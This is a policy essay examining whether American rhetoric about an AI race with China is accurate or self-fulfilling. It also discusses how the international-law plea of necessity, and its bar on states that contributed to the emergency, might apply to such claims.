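Witnesses at the April hearing did not all describe China the same way. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, said that China had "grand ambitions to overtake the United States by 2030" but lacked the money, talent and chips to do it. This conflicts less with Chan's account than it seems to, because although the State Council did set a goal of world leadership by 2030, a country can want the world's best AI industry without wanting to build AGI.

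It matters whether China is staying out of an AGI race by choice. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* says China is competing "on a different axis", the deployment of AI, partly because it recognises its own constraints. Chan also gives two reasons: a shortage of compute and capital, and Beijing's own priorities. If the priorities matter more, an American crash programme risks provoking a race that China doesn't want. If the shortages matter more, American chip controls may be what is keeping China out, and Beijing could change its mind once Chinese factories make enough advanced chips. Nobody outside the leadership can say how much each reason counts. If China gets those chips, a better test will be whether its government concentrates them in one project.

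### The machine in Shenzhen

China has a national project that Chan calls "Manhattan Project-like", but its purpose is to make chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, a type that only ASML sells. The prototype could produce the light but had not yet made a working chip. Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. Meanwhile, SMIC has begun testing a Chinese machine of an older type, from a company linked to Huawei.

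Reuters described the prototype as the product of a six-year state effort, which would have started in about 2019. That year, the Dutch government, under American pressure, held back the first of these ASML machines that a Chinese company had ordered. Chan counts this, together with the restrictions on Huawei, as the first of two sets of American measures that put China's chip programme into "high gear". The second set, Biden's controls of 2022 and 2023, led Beijing to seek self-sufficiency in almost every part of the supply chain, from machines to finished chips.

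The programme's origins, like those of China's wider drive for self-reliance, predate the restrictions. China founded its two largest chip factories, Hua Hong in the 1990s and SMIC in 2000, and in 2014 it set out to lead the world in every major part of the industry by 2030. Chinese institutes had been researching extreme ultraviolet lithography with state money since the late 2000s. But before 2019 Chinese chipmakers could hope to buy an extreme ultraviolet machine from ASML, so there was no urgent need for a Chinese copy.

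Chan quotes the new Five-Year Plan's call for "extraordinary measures" in chips and other technologies, which he interprets as an effort to break through the American-led controls. The controls Chinese officials are responding to certainly exist, but neither Altman nor Helberg produced evidence for the Chinese AGI project they described.

The Shenzhen machine doesn't prove that China has a national project to build AGI, though Americans could easily mistake it for proof. China would want advanced chips for phones, cars and weapons even if AGI were impossible. But the machine could eventually end the shortage of compute that now limits Chinese AI companies.

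### The projects of 2025 and 2026

On 24 November 2025, Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which launched the Genesis Mission and in which he declared that "America is in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. He did not name the rival there, but Free Malaysia Today's *Trump launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to speed AI-driven research* (2025) described the order as part of his strategy for staying ahead of China. Trump compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, but Scientific American pointed out that he did not give it a defined budget.

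Genesis gives scientists AI tools and access to federal data. By July 2026 it was a $5 billion effort with several agencies contributing (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*). That is less than 1% of what the four big American technology companies plan to spend this year. In October, the Energy Department awarded $159 million for larger projects (Edward Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). Some of the mission's money may not be new. Its head, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

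The Department of Energy's language has become more ambitious than its projects. In its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), officials said that the awards, which brought the first-year total to 297 projects, would advance "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". A Chinese official who reads only the headline might mistake these separate research projects for a crash programme to build one superhuman system.

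China's newest projects concern data and control over its own models. The USCC reported in a bulletin of 10 November 2026 that China had inaugurated a state-owned National Data Group and proposed rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models. In August, the USCC had urged Congress to write a national data strategy, after warning that China was turning data into a strategic asset. The nationalist Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) mocked this in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), whose headline portrays the Americans as complaining that China has every advantage and that they must copy it.

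The Commission now describes its rival differently. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff research paper from March, argued that China's open models and its factory data reinforce each other, so controls on training compute might not prevent a Chinese advantage. This is much closer to Chan's description than to Helberg's. The latest annual report, USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), came out on 18 November and has a chapter on China's bid to control AI technology "from Wafer to Weights". Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists the report's main proposals on AI and data, which include safety assessments for Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in sensitive uses, and an "American data initiative".

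Two days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called China's release of open-weight models a deliberate, state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent on it, and urged the United States to "Build the American Alternative". Chan gives a more ordinary explanation, that Chinese companies release their models to win users. Limits on exporting China's best models, if Beijing adopts them, would also be hard to reconcile with the committee's account. Whichever explanation is right, the United States can copy a rival's open-weight models or data strategy fairly safely, because neither requires anyone to skip safety work.

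| Project | Status | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| China's "AGI Manhattan Project", as Altman described it in 2017 | No evidence that it existed | AGI |
| China's New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | Government policy | A world-leading AI industry by 2030 |
| Review Commission's "Manhattan Project-like program", 2024 | Proposal that Congress has not carried out | AGI |
| China's AI Plus initiative, 2025 | Government policy | Wider use of AI across the economy |
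| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Funded, at about $5 billion | Faster scientific research |
| China's chipmaking-machine effort | Funded, with a prototype | Advanced chips without foreign machines |

The two projects aimed at AGI have only ever existed as claims or proposals. The organisations openly trying to build AGI are companies, most of them American, and they began when neither side had a government project.

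### Who provoked whom

The strongest reply to the critics is that neither country got its ambitions from the other. China announced its 2030 goal nine months before Washington cut off ZTE and five years before the United States imposed export controls on the whole country. A Chinese government that wanted to lead the world in a technology with obvious military uses would have worried any American president, however tactful Washington had been. American companies already led in AI and would have continued without a Chinese plan. This reply convincingly explains why the plans exist, but it explains their timing and scale less well.

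China's 2017 plan affected American policy, since the officials who restricted chips cited it. They would probably have restricted some chips anyway because of the Chinese military. The State Council could have foreseen that a public deadline for leading the world in AI would alarm Americans, and it could have set growth targets without one. But there is nothing wrong with wanting a leading industry, so China was not much at fault for contributing to the American response.

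The Review Commission's 2024 proposal had no visible effect on China. AI Plus, which followed nine months later, did not mention AGI, and the Five-Year Plan's cautious line on it came after years of official interest. The commissioners may therefore have been careless without provoking China, but they could have asked for evidence before calling for a race. In June 2026 James Moylan, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed that the Commerce Department report to Congress every year on China's advanced AI, which would cost little and provoke nobody.

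Genesis is too recent to judge. China's Five-Year Plan came out four months later, but Genesis can't explain much in it because the Party had already approved the plan's main proposals in October 2025.

American restrictions sped up China's work on chipmaking machines, and this was as foreseeable as the wider push for Chinese chips. But a less provocative policy that protected the United States equally well may not have existed, because selling China the most advanced machines would have given it the capacity that American officials feared.

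The plea of necessity therefore depends on what an official cites. An official who cites a Chinese race to AGI is, like the Americans who feared the missile gap, pleading an emergency that the public evidence doesn't show, so the question of prior fault doesn't arise. An official who cites the 2030 goal is describing a real ambition that Washington did not create. Prior fault becomes a serious objection when an official cites China's growing ability to make its own advanced chips, because Washington sped up that development.

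## Race rhetoric and whether it makes itself true

No public evidence shows that China has a crash programme to build AGI, but Americans might help to bring one about by insisting that it exists. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false belief can change people's conduct until the belief comes true. In his main example, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail makes depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. He also described two nations that are convinced they will go to war with each other. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and these preparations help to cause the war.

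American talk of an AI race can make itself true only if it first describes China inaccurately, because an accurate account of a rival is only a warning. Chinese leaders must then hear the talk, draw some conclusion from it, and do something they would not otherwise have done. Critics have shown much more about who promotes the race story, and what it gets wrong, than about its effect on Chinese decisions.

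### Who told Americans there was a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, compared the rhetoric with China's policies in a book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), he and Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim ask which Americans promoted the story and what they wanted from it. Liu, a journalist, sets out much of their case in Transformer, drawing on advertisements, congressional testimony, lobbying websites and companies' submissions to the government.

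Liu dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon found these fears useful. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. The Intercept (2019) reported that a year later Palmer Luckey, founder of the military technology company Anduril, called for an American AI programme modelled on the nuclear arms race.

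Other companies wanted Pentagon contracts. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. That can't be true of total spending, because American companies have far outspent Chinese ones, though Wang may have meant only spending by governments or armies. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. China's real progress could explain much of that rise without any lobbying.

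After ChatGPT came out, companies used race rhetoric mainly against regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed it, but mainly on the grounds that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than their use. In 2025 OpenAI sent the White House policy proposals that mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it to support every request, including one for freedom to train on copyrighted work.

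*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, a 2026 study of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, quotes a speaker who cautioned senators against adopting regulations that China had put in place. Opponents of regulation could therefore argue both that it would slow America while China raced ahead and that it was a Chinese idea.

A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, and Liu accepts that some people who promote the story sincerely believe it. Its promoters also disagree about what follows from it. Anthropic wants tight chip controls so that China can't catch up, whereas Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Since the story is used to support opposite policies, it is unlikely to explain the choice between them. But it does make it easier to win support for American action of some kind. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu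 that people in Washington know that if you "attach the word China to anything", you can get it done.

### The 2025 AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House made the slogan official policy. It put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its AI Action Plan, which opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Officials compared this with the space race and proposed to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state AI laws, speed up the building of data centres, buy more AI for the government and export American technology widely. They also wanted to remove references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal safety frameworks (Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). But the plan also supported research on understanding and controlling AI models, and government tests of the national security risks they pose.

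Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later went further when he ordered the armed forces to use AI in various military systems. He wrote that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. American officials rarely plead necessity so openly, though Hegseth was discussing military AI, not the training of superintelligence.

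Democrats have used similar language. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said that if America fell behind China on AI it would fall behind everywhere. So a Chinese official who found the Action Plan threatening would have had little reason to expect the next administration to sound very different.

### How wrong is the talk about China?

In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon. These advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not a sufficient one. According to Liu, China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Prominent Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao also think real AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world. A government that took these views seriously would have little reason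 to gamble on training ever larger language models.

Some Chinese companies have been more ambitious. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* reports that Alibaba's chief executive presented a "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" at a conference in Hangzhou in September 2025, and that the company's shares jumped. A year later Alibaba unveiled what it called China's most powerful AI chip and announced plans to train a new model and expand its data centres, as Chan Ho-Him (2026) reported for Fortune.

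The critics can reasonably point to the gap in funding. Zhipu, another Chinese company with AGI ambitions, raised around $2 billion in total, including its public share sale, while Microsoft alone put more than six times as much into OpenAI. Alibaba's chief executive also had an interest in impressing investors. But many American claims about AGI are sales talk too, and critics who say the real race to AGI is between American companies can hardly dismiss Alibaba for being only a company.

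The race story combines two claims. The modest one, that China wants to lead the world in AI and is competing hard, is true. The historian Niall Ferguson, for instance, describes a "barely controlled" AI race between the superpowers in a June 2026 working paper. The strong claim is that the Chinese state is racing to AGI to dominate everybody else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no such race was under way, although some people seemed to believe it had started. Only the strong claim could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the modest one was true to begin with.

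### What Chinese listeners hear

Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, pointed out that Chinese leaders could also hear what American companies were telling Washington. If those leaders came to believe that losing the race meant permanent subjection, they might rush to catch up, or they might try to stop everyone's progress by disrupting the production of advanced chips, perhaps by moving against Taiwan. This is a prediction, and Werner cites no Chinese decision that resulted from such a belief.

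The most direct evidence of how Chinese listeners reacted is an anecdote. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant in one meeting said that the plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails, and pointed to its opening words. The effect is plausible, since Americans who want safety rules have the same trouble with claims that China won't follow any. But this was one person's remark, relayed by an American who doubts that rivalry is the right way to think about AI, and it doesn't show that any Chinese rule became weaker. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang presented a Chinese plan for governing AI that called for "global solidarity" and for technology that people could control.

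Perhaps Chinese officials didn't need Americans to tell them about a rivalry. In Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), one guest said that people on both sides use race talk as a tool, but thought this was more common in the United States and that in China the idea was "more baked into the dynamic". If so, American speeches may mostly confirm what people in Beijing already assume. Chinese state media also track the competition themselves. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap between the two countries' best models had shrunk to around 3%, the lowest on record.

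Chinese listeners could also believe only part of the story. They might decide that the first country to reach superintelligence will rule the world, which is what Werner feared. Or they might conclude only that Americans want to dominate China. People's Daily Online dismisses the "China AI threat" as hype, and the Global Times treats American AI policy as a plan to hold China back, so state media seem to be spreading the second idea much more than the first.

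The second idea could be enough to make China accelerate. In the game described earlier, China does so once it thinks the United States is more likely than not to accelerate, whatever it believes about superintelligence. But Chinese leaders can estimate that likelihood from what Americans are doing. They can learn more about American intentions from the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending on data centres than from the cover of a policy document.

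### Looking for a Chinese decision

Some Chinese decisions came close to American announcements, but the timing is weak evidence that they were replies to American rhetoric. The State Council issued its AI Plus initiative a month after the Action Plan, but Li had announced the initiative in March 2024, so it can't have originated as a reply. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of one trillion yuan in support for the AI industry. That announcement came in January 2025, the same week that Trump presented Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. A bank can't prepare such a programme in a few days, though it may have chosen the date with Stargate in mind. Even a Chinese reply to Stargate would not prove that speeches matter, because Stargate was also an investment.

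Early in 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that travellers would give away secrets or that Washington would have them detained and use them as bargaining chips. Canada had arrested a Huawei executive at Washington's request in 2018, so rhetoric was not the only reason for this precaution.

The clearest case concerns chips. In July 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said on television that Washington wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported that some senior Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting, and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20. If the report is right, Lutnick's words changed a Chinese decision, or at least brought it forward. But Beijing was already trying to replace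 American chips, and a plan to make China dependent on them would have worried its leaders however politely he had described it. The decision also left Chinese developers with less compute, so it probably slowed Chinese AI in the short run.

Other causes are easier to trace. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, dates China's "AI fever" to AlphaGo's victory over the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, which more than 280 million Chinese viewers watched. When AlphaGo played China's own champion the next year, Beijing banned live coverage to avoid a national humiliation. The head of DeepSeek later blamed bans on advanced chips for the company's difficulties, as quoted in IT Brief New Zealand.

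No known Chinese decision to speed up AI development can be tied to American race talk rather than to chip controls, American investment or commercial ambition. This is weak evidence either way, because outsiders don't have access to the Chinese leadership's discussions, and talk might work slowly, making many officials a little more suspicious without prompting any one decision that could be dated. Still, when Chinese officials announce a countermeasure, they can usually point to an American rule or tariff.

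Race rhetoric could also have made itself true without persuading anyone in Beijing. In Merton's story, the depositors ruin the bank whether or not the banker believes the rumour. According to Liu, Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's top officials came back to China, and that those officials calculated every move to stop China from getting ahead in AI. If the officials' belief in a race to AGI helped to produce the chip controls, it also contributed to whatever the controls did in China. This is the strongest case that the rhetoric mattered. But officials also had military reasons for the controls, and a critic who has already blamed Washington for the controls can't count the same harm again as an effect of rhetoric.

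### Beijing's words in Washington

There is much better evidence that Chinese words changed American conduct. The State Council's 2017 plan spoke of seizing a major strategic opportunity and building "China's first-mover advantage" in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself quoted these lines in *AGI*, a 2019 slide presentation. Americans reacted quickly. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described the United States as on the edge of a defining moment comparable to the space race. Five years later, a commerce official cited the 2030 goal to defend the chip controls.

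China really did want to lead, so this was not a self-fulfilling prophecy. But Americans have embellished the goal. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI presents China's goal of becoming the world's leading centre of AI as a plan aimed at the United States, although China could hardly reach that goal without overtaking the current leader. Reading the 2030 goal as a deadline for AGI would be a much bigger distortion.

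China's leaders also tell a story about a hostile rival. In March 2023, five months after Biden's first countrywide chip export controls on China, Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China. This is a fair description of US policy on advanced chips. Jake Sullivan had promised to keep as large a lead as possible, and Liu, who criticises the American race story, also calls Biden's policy a containment strategy.

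The claim becomes doubtful when Chinese commentators apply it to Americans who want to slow AI down. If Beijing treats every proposal for restraint as a trick, Americans will stop making such proposals, and the officials left in charge will be those who trust only in an American lead. The commerce ministry's hostile reply in September to Amodei's essay is a step in this direction, though Amodei gave the ministry an opening by also asking for tighter chip controls. People in Washington could cite the reply as proof that talks are pointless. But the two governments have kept discussing AI guardrails, so this prophecy hasn't come true either.

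### A race without a finish line

Some critics think the race metaphor would be wrong even if China were going as fast as it could. The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that, unlike the race to the Moon, competition in AI has no finish line. Rivals soon copy each advance, so a country could only win for good by using a brief lead to conquer or disarm the other. They point to o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering, which came out in September 2024. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later.

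Arbel and Tokson accept that countries have kept a lead in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography for decades. But they argue that those leads depend on factories, huge investment and skills that engineers learn on the job, whereas knowledge about AI spreads through papers, services that anybody can query and researchers who change employers. Their argument is persuasive about AI methods but less so about compute, which depends on the kind of factories they describe.

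The main reason to believe in a finish line is that AI might improve itself so fast that a short lead would keep growing. Arbel and Tokson replied in May 2026 that technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would let competitors catch up. By September, Amodei was saying that AI's help in building AI had drastically sped up progress. A speed-up makes a finish line harder to rule out, but it doesn't prove that the leader will pull away for good, since Chinese companies can use AI for research too.

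Those who say the race isn't real also warn that race talk could create the contest it describes, by leading each government to read the other's investment as a threat. These positions are consistent because the word "race" covers two claims: that two governments are hurrying, and that whoever gets there first wins lasting dominance. Talk could make the first claim true, but the second depends on the technology and on what the loser can still do. Two governments could therefore talk themselves into taking all the risks of a race even if winning it would not bring lasting dominance.

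A president whose speeches had frightened China into accelerating could truthfully say that China was accelerating. To plead necessity, he would still have to show that a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of haste, and the fact that both countries were hurrying would not help him show that.

### Applying the contribution test

On the evidence so far, American talk of an AI race has had little effect in China. Lutnick's remarks probably hastened China's turn away from the H20 chip, and the Action Plan may have weakened Chinese advocates of safety rules, but nobody has shown that the talk made Chinese developers go faster. China would almost certainly have its AI ambitions without this talk, since they began when American officials hardly mentioned a race. If Beijing starts a crash programme in the next few years, the performance of American models could be enough to prompt it.

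American officials could have foreseen the danger. Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that the story of an AI race carries risks even if no real race develops. Thilo Hagendorff repeated the warning in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), adding that both the story and a real race make precautions and cooperation less likely. By 2024 Werner had spelled out how Beijing might react. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, Kerry McInerney notes that the rhetoric became more prominent despite such warnings, and argues that it revived old Western fears of domination by China. A Chinese listener who noticed this would have even less reason to think that Americans objected only to certain uses of AI. Most of these warnings appeared in academic journals and small magazines, which few officials read, but officials should have expected something similar because of the security dilemma.

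A less provocative course was readily available. In 2016 the Obama White House recommended watching other countries' progress without announcing a race. Werner offers the best defence of the rhetoric, arguing that fear of China was about the only thing that could still get both American parties to spend public money on a large project. That might excuse a senator who needed votes for chip factories, but it is a weaker excuse for the officials who wrote the Action Plan, because federal agencies could carry out most of its measures without a new law. The officials could have issued the same instructions without opening the plan with a promise of global dominance.

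## Necessity in international law and the bar on states that contributed

In international law, unlike in politics, a plea of necessity must meet fixed conditions. Under one of them, in Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state may not rely on necessity if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity". The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who work for the United Nations, finished the articles in 2001, and its yearbook (2007) contains the text and an official commentary. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts generally treat Article 25 as binding on every state.

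The drafters distrusted the plea because governments had abused it. When Germany invaded neutral Belgium in August 1914, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told the Reichstag that necessity knows no law. The drafters call this perhaps the classic case of abuse. They therefore worded Article 25 negatively, so that a state may not plead necessity unless it meets every condition.

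### The conditions

The state must be protecting an "essential interest". The International Law Commission did not define this term, and governments have cited the environment, the safety of civilians and the survival of the state itself. In 1967 the oil tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. After other methods had failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification, but no other country protested.

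The interest must face a "grave and imminent peril". The danger must be objectively established, and a fear that it might exist is not enough. A distant danger can still be imminent if it is certain to arrive. Some scientific uncertainty is acceptable if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly showed a peril.

Breaking the rule must be the "only way" to protect the interest. A state must take any lawful alternative, including working with other states, even if it is more expensive or less convenient. Even a state with no alternative may do only what is strictly necessary. Arbitrators applied a similar standard when the Ottoman Empire blamed its finances for a late payment to Russia. They thought it was clearly an exaggeration to say that paying about six million francs would have endangered the empire.

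The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole. The pleading state must weigh its own interest against these in a way that is reasonable from everyone's point of view, not just its own. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has added that a state is not the sole judge of whether it meets the conditions.

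States cannot plead necessity for breaches of certain obligations, such as those in some treaties on the conduct of war, or of the most basic rules, including the bans on aggression and genocide. A successful plea excuses a breach only while the emergency lasts. The state may still have to compensate others for their losses, because otherwise it could protect itself at the expense of an innocent country.

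### How much contribution is too much?

An earlier draft, from 1980, denied the plea to a state that had "contributed to the occurrence of the state of necessity". The final version kept this bar almost unchanged but made bigger changes to whose interests count. In 1980 the essential interest had to belong to the state making the plea, and that state had to consider only the harm to the country whose rights it was breaching. Since 2001 a state has also been able to invoke the interests of the whole international community, but it must consider harm to those interests too. An American government could therefore say that it was protecting the world from dangerous Chinese AI, but it would also have to count the risk that its own AI posed to the world.

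Neither text says how large a contribution has to be, but the International Law Commission's commentary says it must be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". The commentary doesn't require the contribution to be unlawful, or say whether the state must have been careless or able to foresee the result. The bar therefore clearly covers the contribution test's two questions about cause but leaves the two about fault open. If fault is irrelevant, the bar is as strict as the old Colorado rule, which applied even to Robinson's innocent driver.

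The drafters meant the bar to be strict. Two related defences are force majeure, when events make it impossible to obey a rule, and distress, when an official breaks a rule to save lives. A state loses these defences if the situation is due to its own conduct, but it loses the defence of necessity even if it only contributed to the situation.

### Hungary and the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build dams and locks on the Danube at Gabčíkovo, in what is now Slovakia, and Nagymaros, in Hungary. Opposition grew in Hungary during the 1980s, as scientists warned of damage to wetlands, groundwater and Budapest's drinking water. In 1989 Hungary suspended its part of the work and then abandoned the Nagymaros dam. When the dispute reached the ICJ, Hungary argued that ecological necessity had justified breaking the treaty.

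The court ruled against Hungary on this point in 1997. The judges accepted that protecting the environment could be an essential interest, but they thought the dangers were too uncertain in 1989 to count as imminent. Hungary also had other ways to deal with them, such as treating river water for Budapest, although both countries agreed that this would cost more.

The judges added that Hungary would have lost even if it had proved an emergency, because it had helped to cause one. Hungary had signed the treaty with some knowledge of the environmental effects. It asked to slow the work in 1983 and to speed it up in February 1989, then stopped work three months later. Czechoslovakia had agreed to both changes, so Hungary's conduct before the stoppage was lawful. The judges acknowledged that Hungary was going through profound political change in 1989, but they still held the new policymakers to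 what their predecessors had done, so a change of government doesn't cancel a state's contribution.

The court did not measure how much Hungary's conduct had added to the danger, or ask whether the danger would have existed anyway, so contribution was easy to prove. The result is uncomfortable, because the bar applied to a state that was trying to leave a project it had come to think was dangerous. But the judges had already rejected the plea on other grounds, so their remarks on contribution didn't decide the case.

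### One crisis, several verdicts

Arbitrators disagreed about whether Argentina had contributed to the collapse of its economy at the end of 2001. In the 1990s the Argentine government had fixed the peso at one US dollar, sold its gas companies and promised investors that gas tariffs would follow the dollar. During the crisis it defaulted on its debts, let the peso fall and froze the tariffs in pesos. American investors brought claims under Argentina's investment treaty with the United States, and Argentina pleaded necessity.

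The tribunal that heard a claim by CMS, an American gas company, rejected Argentina's plea in 2005 and awarded the company $133 million. The arbitrators accepted that the crisis had both foreign and domestic causes, and asked whether Argentina's contribution had been substantial. They decided that it had, because the policies of successive governments since the 1980s had significantly worsened the crisis. They didn't identify any one policy as decisive, or say what would have happened without it.

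In 2006 another tribunal decided a claim by LG&E, an American energy company with shares in Argentine gas distributors. It held that Argentina had faced a state of necessity for almost 17 months and owed nothing for its conduct in that period. The arbitrators relied mainly on a clause in the investment treaty about public order and essential security, and used Article 25 as support. They said that LG&E had not proved that Argentina helped to cause the crisis, and they credited the government for trying to make it less severe. One arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both tribunals and joined both decisions.

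The two tribunals differed on the law as well as the facts. The CMS tribunal treated a country's long record of poor policies as enough to show a substantial contribution. The LG&E tribunal required the investor to prove the contribution, and it counted the government's efforts during the crisis in the government's favour.

A third tribunal agreed with the first and in 2007 awarded about $106 million to the American energy company Enron, which had gone bankrupt in the meantime. It found that Argentina had contributed substantially to the crisis, since outside events were not entirely to blame. In 2010 a review committee annulled the ruling on necessity and the damages that depended on it. The committee objected that the arbitrators had relied on an economist's evidence without first deciding what the legal test was. An economist may conclude that bad policies deepened a crisis, but the arbitrators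 still had to decide whether that counted as a contribution under Article 25 and whether the state had to be at fault. The committee didn't answer these questions itself, because it could only correct serious failures in how the tribunal had reached its decision.

In 2011 another tribunal, in a case about an Italian company's water concession, said that a state's well-meant but ill-conceived policies could count as contributing to the situation of necessity. This seems the most natural reading of Article 25, and it weakens the position of officials who defend chip controls by pointing to their good intentions.

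### Doubts about the rule

Robert Sloane's *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* (2012) questions whether Article 25 deserves its authority. Customary law is supposed to come from what states do and accept as law, but when the ICJ declared the necessity plea customary in 1997, it cited only the International Law Commission's draft. The Commission cited the Court in support of the final article in 2001, and in 2004 the Court again treated the plea as custom without analysis. If Sloane is right, the bar on states that contributed may also be less firmly established than tribunals have assumed.

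Sloane also worried that a general necessity plea gives a state "two bites at the apple" if the rule it broke already allows for necessity. National courts and parliaments can control such a defence, but international law has no reliable equivalent. He would prefer judges to weigh the competing interests openly. A state's contribution would then presumably count against it but not always decide the case.

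The bar's worst fault is that it is all or nothing. Hardly any government is blameless in a financial crisis, so a tribunal has to decide whether the state's contribution was "substantial", and if it was, the state loses the plea altogether. The law could fix this by judging the emergency measure by its effects and making the state pay for its earlier contribution to the crisis. Article 25 leaves little room for this, though tribunals could achieve part of it through compensation.

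The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a restatement of the law on cyber operations by an international group of experts, accepts that a state may plead necessity when it faces a grave and imminent cyber peril. Germany and the Netherlands have taken similar positions. The plea suits such emergencies because the victim often doesn't know who is attacking. A state may take countermeasures only against a state that has wronged it, whereas necessity could excuse interfering with a server in a country that has done nothing wrong.

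But victims of cyberattacks have often contributed to them. In 2017 the WannaCry program locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. It spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency had kept secret and exploited until someone leaked the agency's tool. If the US government had disabled foreign servers to stop the program, its contribution to the attack would have been hard to call peripheral. It would face the same objection if it loosened its safety rules and then had to stop AI agents that had escaped from an American laboratory.

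### What trade law forgives

Trade law, by contrast, has a security exception that does not exclude states that contributed to the situation. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, allows a government to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations". Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), who reprint the text in *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, point out that for decades states avoided invoking the exception in formal disputes.

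*Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first WTO panel report to interpret this exception. Russia had stopped many Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and argued that only it could judge its security needs. The panel disagreed and decided for itself whether there was an emergency. It found that there was, because relations between the two countries had broken down in 2014 and the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict.

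In deciding whether an emergency existed, the panel held that it was "not relevant to this determination" which state bore responsibility for the emergency under international law. It also declined to assign responsibility for the events of 2014. The General Assembly had condemned Russia's occupation of Crimea, yet Russia won the case. A state that had substantially caused the danger could therefore still use the exception, whereas its plea would probably have failed under Article 25.

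The WTO panel still imposed a modest test of good faith. A state can't relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest, and its measures must have a plausible connection to the emergency. Beyond that, the panel let Russia decide what was necessary. A state that staged an emergency as an excuse to protect local companies might fail the good-faith test, but a state that provoked a real emergency could pass it.

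Later panels were stricter about what counts as an emergency. In 2022 the United States lost cases over its tariffs on steel and aluminium and over its rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China" (Jaffe, 2026, *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*). The Hong Kong panel defined an emergency as a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states. Relations between the United States and China do not seem to meet that standard, since their leaders still hold summits and their companies trade on a huge scale.

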